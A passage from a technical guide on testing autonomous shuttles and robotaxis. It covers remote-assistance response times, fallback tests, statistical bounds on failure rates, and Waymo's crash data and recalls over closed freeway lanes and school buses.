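Exponent also summarises research showing that attentive drivers take about 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to an expected hazard, and 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. These times are for people who are already driving. At 10 m/s, the shuttle covers 20 to 30 m in 2 to 3 seconds, so it could reach an obstacle detected at 20 m before anybody touched the brake. A remote operator also has to wait for the picture and work out what it shows. A handover is therefore suitable when the shuttle has already stopped or can report the problem well in advance.

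Operators also get less practice as the controller improves. Suppose a shuttle needs urgent help once in 1,000 hours, and one operator watches ten shuttles for eight hours a day. The operator will handle an urgent case about every 12 shifts. If better software makes such cases ten times rarer, the operator will handle one about every six months. The team should measure response times with unannounced drills, some of them late in a quiet shift, because an operator who expects a test will probably respond faster.

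A drill should continue after the operator answers. Cruise's remote staff connected quickly and saw the collision and the pull-over. A bystander called the emergency services, but Koopman found no sign that the remote staff or anyone else at Cruise did. The company first classified the crash as minor, and its crisis team did not learn until early the next morning that the car had dragged the woman. Staff abandoned Cruise's written response plan as "too manually intensive". Koopman recommends practising such plans regularly. For the shuttle, a drill could end when the passengers are safe, the emergency services have the correct location, and the engineers know what happened.

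### When the whole fleet asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and put many traffic lights out. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars freezing mid-ride, and videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, which delayed answers and added to the congestion. The 7,000 figure counts only successful crossings, so it can't show how often the cars failed.

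More frequent requests for help can overwhelm a control room, because waiting times can grow much faster than demand. Suppose 300 cars share ten operators, and each request takes a minute to answer. On a normal day each car drives for an hour between requests, so about five requests arrive per minute. The operators can handle ten, so cars hardly wait. During a power cut, each car needs help after every 15 minutes of driving, four times as often. The queue then grows until each car waits about 15 minutes for every 15 it drives, and half the fleet is standing still.

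Doubling the number of operators or halving the number of requests for help would remove most of that queue. Waymo has chosen to reduce the requests. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports a planned software change across the fleet, which Smart Cities Dive (2025) says will let the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". The team then has to test whether the cars still make the right choice when they no longer request help.

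During the power cut, Waymo also told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that normal service resumed by Sunday evening, the day after the cut. A fleet recall is itself a fallback, so the campus team should rehearse it with every shuttle requesting help, some roads blocked, and the radio link slow. Each shuttle also needs a time limit for unanswered requests and a safe default when the limit expires. It should make any request before entering an intersection, so that it waits at the stop line if the answer is delayed.

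### Stopping too little and too much

Stopping can be dangerous, although engineers often treat it as safe because a stationary vehicle cannot run into anything. Wolf describes an off-road vehicle that slows down while climbing a slope because its software has detected an obstacle. The vehicle loses traction and starts to slide, and it could roll over. Wolf suggests that it may be better to hit the obstacle and stop later, as expert drivers sometimes do. The shuttle is unlikely to roll over, but it could stop in a fire lane, or where passengers would step out into traffic.

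A better fallback depends on where the shuttle is. Suppose 40 m of the route crosses a fire lane, which takes the shuttle 4 seconds to clear at 10 m/s. If a sensor fails during the crossing, the shuttle might continue slowly on its remaining sensors, but it should stop at once if a person is in its path or it has just hit something. Checking the sensors before entering the lane makes a failure during the crossing less likely.

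A shuttle that stops at every doubt would be of little use. Wolf notes that worst-case assumptions make autonomous vehicles systematically underperform. Frequent stopping can also make a system less safe. If six shuttles each make ten needless stops a day, and an operator needs three minutes to clear each one, the operator spends three hours a day clearing false alarms. After a few weeks, the operator may clear a real alarm without checking it properly. Managers may also respond to complaints by making the monitor less sensitive.

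The team should therefore set a limit on needless stops. If the shuttle still exceeds that limit with filtering and graded braking, lowering its normal speed gives the main controller more time and may allow the monitor to intervene less (see the table of switching distances).

### A checklist of fallback tests

The tests below follow the shuttle from the first sign of trouble until it returns to service. The team should repeat the stopping tests with a second fault added at the start of the stop, halfway through and just before the shuttle comes to rest. They should begin with faults that could share a cause with the one that triggered the fallback.

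| What to test | How to test it | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| ODD exit | cross each limit separately, then with the relevant sensor dirty | shuttle responds while it can still stop safely |
| Independent monitor | delete a pedestrian from the main controller's object list | monitor still brakes |
| Switching time | obstacle at 20 m, lowest grip in the ODD, computer fully loaded | stops short; log shows the time each step took |
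| Backup alone | start it from the worst states in which the monitor hands over | no collision |
| Stopping place | trigger the fallback in a fire lane, on a slope and at a crosswalk | chosen place matches the written rule for that location |
| Fault during the fallback | cut the scanner's power or weaken one brake circuit while stopping | shuttle still reaches a safe stop |
| After a collision | soft dummy hit from the front and side, then left underneath; correct map, then wrong map | no movement until a person confirms that the area is clear |
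| No answer | cut the radio link after the shuttle requests help | safe default when the time limit expires |
| Whole fleet | every shuttle requests help within one minute | longest wait stays within the limit; emergency routes stay clear |
| Wrong answer | operator approves a move while a person stands in front | monitor blocks the command |
| Restart | clear the alarm while its cause is still present | shuttle stays stopped |
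| Needless stops | several full days of normal service | count stays within the agreed limit |

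## How much testing is enough

The fallback checklist gives a pass condition for each test but not how many times to run it. A shuttle that stops correctly once may still fail the next time, so the team needs a way to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from a series of passes.

### What a clean record supports

The formula for the cost of random simulation gives this limit when solved for the failure rate p instead of the number of runs n. The limit is the value of p at which n passes in a row would have only a 5 per cent chance:

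$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 95 per cent confidence, 59 passes without a failure support a failure rate below 5 per cent, and 300 support a rate below 1 per cent. Ten passes with one foam prop support only a rate below 26 per cent.

The confidence level describes the test method, not the probability that the shuttle is safe. If a company runs 59 trials on each of 20 bad prototypes with a 5 per cent failure rate, it can expect about one of them to finish without a failure.

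Trials that include a failure are still useful, but each failure raises the limit. With one failure the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3, so 300 trials with one failure support a failure rate below about 1.6 per cent. The team should fix the number of trials in advance, because if it can stop whenever the figures look good, the stated confidence is too high.

### 275 million miles

For road deaths the same formula gives enormous distances. Fortune (2016) cites 32,028 US road deaths in 2013 and about 3 trillion miles driven a year, which is roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to support the human rate. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the answer is

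$$n = \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would need twelve and a half years just to show that they are no worse than human drivers. If the cars were 20 per cent safer, they would need roughly 6 billion miles for an even chance of showing any improvement, because the difference has to stand out from the chance variation in the number of deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before release. At the time, according to Fortune, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Even 10 million miles without a death would have shown only that the death rate was below 30 per 100 million miles, about 28 times the human rate.

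Aviation engineers had met this problem decades earlier. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) is disappointed that a paper on the RAND calculation mentions neither of its aerospace predecessors, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini. Another contributor recalls the example of an airliner that must have fewer than one accident per billion hours. Supporting that figure by testing would take 3 billion hours, so the hours flown before certification add almost nothing to the confidence engineers already had.

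### Three conditions

The bound is valid only if the trials come from the conditions of use, the system stays the same, and the trials are independent.

An unanticipated condition violates the first requirement. Suppose the team runs its 300 trials on dry asphalt in July and the shuttle passes them all. If 5 per cent of the obstacles it meets over a year appear when the road is covered in wet leaves, and it hits all of them, its real failure rate is at least 5 per cent, five times the 1 per cent limit the trials seemed to support.

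If the team had spread the 300 trials at random over a year of service, about 15 would have taken place on leaves, and the shuttle would have failed them. The great advantage of random trials over a list of chosen ones is that they can include conditions nobody thought of beforehand, though they cannot include conditions that don't exist yet, such as next year's delivery robots.

Software updates violate the second requirement. In the same email discussion, Koopman (2025) counts every update and every change in the operating environment as a potential reason to discard earlier experience. Taken literally, this means that a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every week could never support a claim that its fatality rate is below 75 per 100 million miles.

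Repeated trials are often not independent. If the team runs 10 set-ups 30 times each, and the result depends mainly on the set-up, the 300 runs are equivalent to closer to 10 independent trials than 300. Rerunning a simulation with the same random seed adds no evidence.

The contributor who gave the airliner example accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful because it gives the best case. A claim that fails under ideal assumptions will also fail under realistic ones. That seems the right way to use the bound.

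### Many surprises, each of them rare

Even a billion test miles may do little good if developers use them only to find and fix problems one at a time. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines a vehicle that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. That rate could come from 100 types of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, or from 100,000 types, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Measuring the failure rate cannot show developers which case they face.

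Suppose they drive a billion miles and perfectly fix every type they see. If one type occurs once every m miles on average, the chance of missing it in T miles is $e^{-T/m}$, which is also the share of the original failure rate that remains. The first and last rows below are Koopman's cases, and the middle two follow from the same formula.

| Types of surprise | Miles between occurrences of one type | Share of types seen | Miles between surprises after the fixes |
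|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | almost all | about 22 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 63% | 2.7 million |
| 10,000 | 10 billion | 10% | 1.1 million |
| 100,000 | 100 billion | 1% | 1.01 million |

In the last row, the developers have fixed a thousand problems and the vehicle is 1 per cent better. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare events together make up a large share of the total. Koopman puts a question mark after the term when he applies it to the real world, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that such a distribution could defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

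Much depends on how many types of unusual situation each fix covers. Teaching the shuttle to stop for one chair hardly shortens the tail, but teaching it to stop for anything solid in its path may deal with thousands of types at once. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* also suggests that generalising from observed road data to whole classes of unusual situations will be some help. The vehicle needs its fallback for the situations that remain, and Koopman has since called remote assistance the "unlikely hero" of edge cases.

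### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A team can estimate how much of the tail it has yet to meet from its own log. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as wartime codebreakers. If the log contains N surprises, and N₁ of them belong to types that appear only once, then

$$\text{chance that the next surprise is a new type} \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Suppose the shuttle team has recorded 200 surprises, and 60 are of types seen only once. The next surprise then has about a 60 / 200 = 30 per cent chance of being a new type. This estimate treats the next surprise like a record picked at random from the log. The chance of picking one of the 60 is 30 per cent, and the other 199 records would not have prepared the team for it because none is of the same type.

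With a log of this size, the estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points either way, but it can still distinguish Koopman's two cases. After a billion miles and about a thousand surprises, developers facing 100 types of surprise would have seen almost none of them only once, so the estimate would be close to zero. If there were 100,000 types, nearly all the types seen would have appeared only once, and the estimate would be about 99 per cent.

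The estimate depends on how the team defines a type. If it files "wet leaves" and "wet grass" separately, it will have more types seen once than if it files both under "slippery". Two people could sort the log independently to show how much this matters. The team should also keep recording a situation after fixing the shuttle's response to it. Otherwise a type seen once can never be recorded a second time, and the estimate stays too high.

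### The discovery curve as a stopping rule

A discovery curve plots the number of types of surprise seen against the total number of surprises logged. It climbs steeply at first and flattens as repeats become more common. Its slope is the chance that the next surprise will be of a new type, so the team can stop testing when the slope falls below a level it chose in advance.

Suppose the campus fleet meets a surprise every 15 trips, and the university will accept a new type of surprise once in 500 trips because the fallback should cope with most new types. The slope then has to fall to 15 / 500, or 3 per cent. The log from May to August is shown below.

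| Surprises logged | Types seen | Types seen once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95 | 60 | 30% |
| 400 | 135 | 48 | 12% |
| 800 | 160 | 24 | 3% |

By the end of August the team has reached its target. In October the leaves fall, the students are back, and it gets dark before the shuttle's last run. Of the next 50 surprises, 20 are new types. The team had expected one or two, based on the curve. That estimate was sound for the campus in summer but doesn't hold in autumn conditions.

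The team should therefore start a new curve for each season, site and route, and apply the stopping rule only after the log covers every season in the ODD. It should also check that the curve hasn't flattened because of a poor search. An attendant may have stopped writing things down, or a search program may keep returning to the same weakness, as adaptive stress testing did with repeated waypoints.

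The curve shows the number of failure types but not their severity, so a new type that could kill someone deserves investigation no matter how flat the curve is. There is no agreed rule for combining these considerations. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) list both stopping rules and estimating the remaining risk among the fundamental open questions in scenario-based testing.

### Waymo's average record

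By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance. But the bound for a record with no deaths doesn't apply, because Waymo's record includes at least one. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. One death, regardless of fault, raises the upper bound on the death rate to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the US rate. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths.

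Injury crashes are common enough to compare with human rates. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Waymo took its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It estimated the human rate from police records for the same areas, raised it to account for unreported injury crashes, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

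The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, did an independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, a study not yet peer-reviewed, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narrative of every reported crash from July 2021 to December 2024. They kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including doubtful cases. This left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, whose crash rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The table compares the two analyses for crashes with injuries.

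| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | about 50 million |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 81% lower |

The two human rates differ by a factor of 2.5, which supports Koopman's complaint that the human baseline is hard to establish. The reductions agree because each analysis treated Waymo's cars and human drivers in roughly the same way. Comparing Waymo's higher figure for its own cars with the lower human rate would be unfair to the company, since it mixes minor injuries with police-reported ones, but even then Waymo's rate would be less than half the human one. The reduction therefore looks reliable for those cars on those streets, although both analyses rely on mileage that Waymo supplies.

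The evidence is much less solid for narrower questions. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3 per cent above the human rate, based on two crashes. For collisions with cyclists, they estimated a rate 19 per cent above the human rate, based on three collisions, but the true figure could be anything from 62 per cent below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo's larger and more recent data show 86 per cent fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

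Automatic emergency braking can explain only part of Waymo's result. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) relays some critics' argument that the comparison mostly shows the effect of this braking, because it sets new cars with costly sensors against an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. According to Waymo, such braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes. Waymo's largest reduction among the common crash types is at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. A better-founded objection is that nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

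### Why the critics can also be right

According to Infobae, Koopman objects that aggregate figures can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases. The repeated failures at gates, school buses and flooded roads are edge cases of this kind. An average can be excellent while these failures continue, because it weights each situation by how often it occurs.

Suppose that in 100 million miles, a fleet has 67 injury crashes in ordinary driving, where human drivers would have 377. The fleet drives a thousand of those miles through floodwater, where it crashes once every 100 miles. This adds 10 crashes, for a total of 77, which is still 80 per cent fewer than human drivers would have. That overall figure doesn't help someone decide whether the car may drive in the rainy season.

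Waymo's comparison leaves out many of these failures. Nobody was hurt in the collisions with gates and chains, so they don't count as injury crashes. The comparison also excludes freeways, and when Waymo paused its freeway service over construction zones, NHTSA's data contained no related incident in Phoenix.

Koopman and Widen argue that an acceptable vehicle must meet several criteria at once, and that a better average safety record than human drivers is only one of them. The vehicle must also not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in a way that would be negligent in a person. A bus driver who keeps passing stopped school buses will lose the job, even with a spotless safety record. Teoh and colleagues likewise write that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a deployment "safe". Waymo doesn't claim that it does. The company decides whether a release is safe enough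 through a separate safety case, a structured argument with evidence, and uses the crash data as a check afterwards.

For the shuttle team, this means reporting a result for each situation as well as the total, which takes many more trials. If the team divides 300 passes equally among ten situations, the 30 passes in each support a claim that the failure rate there is below about 10 per cent.

### Integrity levels outside the training data

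Certifiers already assign safety functions a safety integrity level, which corresponds roughly to a tolerable failure rate. The general standard IEC 61508 has four levels. For functions that a system uses only occasionally, they range from about one failure in 10 uses at level 1 to one in 10,000 at level 4. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) proposes adding a class of levels for performance outside the distribution a model was trained on. Certifiers would define degrees of unfamiliarity, estimate how often each occurs in service, and set an acceptable failure rate for each.

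Lohn gives no worked example, but one for the shuttle might look like this. The shares and limits are invented, and the number of passes comes from the bound above.

| Degree of unfamiliarity | Example | Share of obstacles met | Failures allowed | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | pedestrian on a dry day | 90% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| near | pedestrian under an umbrella | 9% | 1% | 300 |
| far | wheelchair user under a rain cape at dusk | 0.9% | 5% | 59 |
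| very far | foam sculpture on a tow line | 0.1% | 20% | 14 |

Multiplying each share by its limit and adding the results gives an overall failure rate of at most 0.25 per cent, or one obstacle in 400. With this table, the team has to test the unfamiliar cases but doesn't need thousands of foam sculptures. The table's weak point is the column of shares. If the "far" cases were 9 per cent of encounters, they alone would contribute 0.45 per cent. A log of surprises, with its estimate of how many are still new, is probably the best evidence a team can get for the shares.

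The proposal also assumes that performance declines in an orderly way as inputs become stranger. Lohn tested this by degrading a thousand photographs in ten ways, such as blur, noise and darkness, each at ten strengths, and showing them to five image classifiers without retraining them. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, though in some cases it fell suddenly, and many small patches hiding an object did more harm than one large patch of the same total area. He concludes that such networks are less brittle than their reputation suggests, and that their bigger problem is making too many errors even on familiar images. If every error counted as a failure, a system that examines ten images a second would need to be 99.999997 per cent accurate to reach even the lowest level in aviation.

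A vehicle can fail suddenly even when one of its components degrades gradually, as the shuttle's braking did when it gradually lost grip. If blur delays detection a little more at each step, one of those steps will cause a collision. Some simulated autopilots passed a hard case and failed an easier one, which shows that harder cases don't always cause more failures. A certifier who uses such levels would therefore need to spread tests across each level rather than run a few at its hardest end.

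## Repairing a failure and testing the repair

When a test or an accident reveals a failure, developers can patch the exact case, repair the whole class of cases it belongs to, or narrow the ODD so that the vehicle no longer meets such cases. They then have to test whether the change worked.

### Three ways to deal with wet leaves

Suppose the shuttle has hit a box on wet leaves at one bend of its loop.

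| Response | Change | Cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | cap the speed at 7.9 m/s on that bend | an afternoon's work and about 3 s per lap | full braking on leaves at that bend |
| Class repair | estimate grip everywhere and set the speed to match | months of work | full braking on leaves, sand, mud and wet paint, in places the engineers don't know |
| Narrower ODD | no service while leaves lie on the loop | several weeks of service a year | spread leaves overnight and see whether the shuttle leaves the depot |

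The patch will almost certainly help at that bend, but leaves also collect at other bends. The class repair covers those bends too, and even spilled sand that nobody thought of. But it adds a friction estimator, which can be wrong. If the shuttle estimates a friction of 0.5 on leaves where it is really 0.2, it will keep driving at 10 m/s, as it did before the repair.

Narrowing the ODD is usually the fastest response, but something has to enforce the limit. If the shuttle relies on the groundskeeper to report leaves and the report comes late, the shuttle will drive onto them anyway. Developers often narrow the ODD at once, work on a repair, and lift the limit when the repair has passed its tests. Waymo followed that order in 2026, when its robotaxis kept driving into closed freeway lanes.

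### Waymo's closed lanes

Between April and November 2026, Waymo's cars entered freeway work zones or closed lanes at least 24 times. The timeline below draws on Waymo's June recall report to NHTSA, Rivers, and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix |
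| from 20 April | Waymo reviews the entries and restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles (recall 26E035) |
| 16 to 29 June | the fleet receives repaired software; freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
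| 1 October to 6 November | eight more entries |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows its ODD to reduce the cars' exposure to freeway closures |
| 9 November | three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, of 4,488 vehicles (recall 26E086) |

Waymo said the May entries happened because the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better perception would fix only the first problem. A car can detect every cone and still drive between them if its planner rates a closed lane as less dangerous than staying near a swerving truck. A tester can separate the two causes by running the car past a closed lane on an empty road, then adding a hazard in the open lane. If the car enters the closed lane only when the hazard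 is present, the problem is probably its priorities.

After the April entries, Waymo made operational changes that included better awareness of freeway closures. A month later, cars in another region entered closed lanes differently, from the adjacent lane. The changes may have worked for planned closures at ramps but done little to keep cars from crossing a row of cones.

The June repair was much broader. Waymo improved how its cars recognized work zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also changed how it identified planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Although this was a class repair with several layers, cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn.

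Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the repair reduced the problem. Entries fell from 13 in spring to 11 in autumn, but Waymo had meanwhile added freeway service in Austin, and the public record does not include how many closures its cars passed correctly. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) requires eight quarterly reports and three annual ones, but these don't settle the question, because such reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy, and all of them had by 29 June.

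### A limit the car can check

The change of 6 November was meant to make the cars encounter fewer closures, but three days later three cars entered closed lanes. A ban on all freeway driving is much easier to enforce, because a car can tell from its map and position whether it is on a freeway. To avoid only the closed stretches, it needs an up-to-date list of closures or has to recognise them itself, which the cars had failed to do.

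California imposed the stricter limit. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and a car that tried the next day to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. According to CBS News, the DMV noted that both incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action.

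Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo stopped its commercial freeway rides in every other market on the same day. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that losing freeways could change the cars' routes, the length of rides and their price compared with Uber or Lyft. This remedy also moves traffic onto city streets, so a team that narrows an ODD should check that it has enough evidence of how its vehicle performs on the roads it will use instead.

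On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a final remedy for the second recall. The interim remedy is to keep Waymo's vehicles off freeways.

### "No collisions or injuries"

According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that none of the autumn entries led to a collision or an injury. That matters, but eleven entries are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. With no collisions in eleven independent trials, the exact form of the rule of three gives an upper limit of 24 per cent on the collision rate per entry, at 95 per cent confidence. Even that limit is too low, because the entries were not independent: three of the cars entered the same closure on 5 November.

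Entries are also a more useful measure than collisions for testing a repair. They happen more often, so a team learns sooner whether the rate has changed. The team also doesn't have to wait for a collision, which in a work zone could involve a road worker, to learn whether the repair worked.

### School buses after the repair

The school-bus recall of December 2025 (25E084) began with a software update. Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the feature then caused a fault it had not caused before. It could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on before the bus had folded in its stop arm.

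Waymo decided on 30 October to release a correction outside its normal schedule. After what it calls "successful validation", it began installing the correction on 5 November and had finished all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November. The report doesn't describe the validation. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, and it declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

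On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff a query about whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Even if the November correction had worked perfectly, the car would still have passed the bus after that answer. Six vehicles passed the bus, including ordinary cars, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers may well be right, but doing better than those drivers is a low standard. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes a further case on 25 March.

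In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's second aim, to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports."

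The fact that most of the incidents came after the correction doesn't prove that it failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is confidential and that a query is not a finding. The defective software was also in wide use for only about two months, while the period since the correction includes most of a school year. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 12 in the next eight months of school, most would have come after the correction, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70 per cent.

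Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools close in summer, and a citation requires somebody to record the car and report it. Waymo would have better evidence if it searched the cars' logs for every stopped school bus and counted how often the car remained stopped.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, what tests it had run, and the criteria and results of each test. It also asked Waymo to list every relevant design change made since March 2020 or planned for the next 120 days. A shuttle team could record the same information for each repair.

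The request defines the problem as the car passing a bus that is preparing to load, loading or finishing, or that has its stop arm out, regardless of the cause. Defining the class of failures by what the vehicle does is a good approach for a repair too. If the shuttle team defines its class as "the shuttle passes a stopped bus", it also has to test for wrong answers from the operator, which would fall outside a class defined as "the shuttle misjudges who is blocking whom".

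### Testing more than the original case

A regression test repeats a case that once failed, to check that the failure has not returned. The team should first run the old software on the reconstructed case. If the old software passes, the reconstruction is missing whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the new software means little. For a self-driving car, replaying recorded traffic stops being realistic once the repaired car brakes where the old one didn't, because the recorded vehicles can't respond to the change. The team then needs simulated traffic that can react.

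The team should keep each regression test and run it on every later release, even those that seem unrelated to the original failure. The school-bus problem appeared when a change to one part of the software triggered an older feature in another part.

People who did not make the repair should also write variants of the case and hide some of them from the engineers who did. For closed lanes, they could vary four properties.

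| Property | Variants |
|---|---|
| Way in | past a ramp sign, between two cones, along the shoulder, behind another car |
| Markers | full row of cones, one cone missing, barrels, police vehicles slowing traffic |
| Reason to swerve | none, stopped truck, debris, car cutting in |
| Closure in the car's data | listed correctly, listed for the wrong night, missing |

These make 192 combinations, and sixteen runs can cover every pair of values. After the April entries, someone listing other ways a car could get into a work zone would probably have included a gap between cones. They might not have thought of a police traffic break, so the table should grow after each new failure.

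If the repaired car passes all 40 variants that its engineers could see but only 31 of 40 hidden ones, they have mostly taught it their own examples. Once the engineers have seen the nine failures, the team needs new hidden variants, just as it needed new foam props.

Repairs can also break something that worked. The team can run the old and new versions of the controller on the same 10,000 simulated scenarios, with the same random seeds, and list every scenario whose result changed. If 40 scenarios now pass and 12 now fail, the new version passes more scenarios overall, but the team still has to explain the 12 new failures because one may be worse than the failure it repaired.

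It also helps to test whether the repaired car still serves the purpose of the old behaviour. Waymo's cars moved off to avoid blocking priority vehicles, so a tester should put an ambulance behind a car that is waiting for a school bus. The June repair made cars slow down when they might be in a work zone, so the team should count needless slowdowns on stretches with no work zone. A car that will never cross a line of cones should be tested with a police officer directing it across.

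### How many closures before the limit is lifted

Suppose a car wrongly entered one closure in 500 before a repair, and the developers claim that the repair has made this ten times less likely. The rate they have to demonstrate is one in 5,000. With 3/n as the upper bound, they need

$$n = 3 \times 5{,}000 = 15{,}000$$

closures without an entry. Shorter trials are tempting because they usually go well. The table gives the chance of finishing without an entry for three repairs of different quality.

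| Closures passed | Repair did nothing (1 in 500) | Ten times better (1 in 5,000) | A hundred times better (1 in 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 15,000 | almost 0% | 5% | 74% |

A useless repair has an 82 per cent chance of getting through 100 closures. A clean run of 1,500 is good evidence that the repair helped at all. The last row also shows that a repair exactly ten times better has only a 5 per cent chance of passing the test that would prove it. Developers therefore need a repair that is much better than they claim, or a longer test that allows for a few entries.

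The old rate is uncertain too. If the one in 500 comes from 13 entries in 6,500 closures, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 290 to one in 940. If it was one in 940, showing a tenfold improvement would take about 28,000 closures without an entry.

Developers also tend to start a repair after an unusually bad week, so the following weeks will probably look better even if the repair did nothing. Waymo's 13 spring entries fell on only three days, and neither recall has any entries from July, August or September. Someone judging the June repair at the end of the summer could easily have concluded that it had worked.

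Like repeated runs of one set-up, passes at the same closure are not independent, so the team should count different closures rather than passes. If 50 test cars each pass four closures a night, they make 200 passes a night and reach 15,000 in 75 nights. But if those 200 passes are spread over 20 new closures each night, reaching 15,000 different closures takes 750 nights, or about two years.

Few companies will wait that long, so they usually have to choose between making a weaker claim and keeping the limit in place. At 20 new closures a night, the cars would encounter 1,500 in 75 nights. With that result, the developers could reasonably say that the repaired cars are better than the old ones, but not that they are ten times better. They might then let a few cars drive unsupervised on stretches with no planned closure, while supervised cars continue towards the larger number.

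A ban makes it harder to collect the evidence needed to lift it, because the cars no longer encounter closures. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist takes over before the car reaches the cones, the team can continue the run in simulation to see whether the car would have entered the closure, and should count doubtful cases as entries. The new software can also run in shadow mode, where it calculates what it would do while a person or an older version drives.

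The developers and the regulator should agree before the trial begins on how many closures it must include. California's DMV says it will review the ban when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, but its public statement doesn't specify how many closures are needed. Without an agreed number, a company that needs to return to freeways has an incentive to call a month without incidents sufficient, and public anger could lead the regulator to keep asking for another month.

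The agreement should also cover what happens if a car enters a closure during the trial. If the software is left unchanged, one entry raises the number needed for the tenfold claim from 15,000 to about 23,700. But the developers will normally want to repair the cause, and the count then has to restart from zero for the repaired version.

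## What certifying bodies ask for

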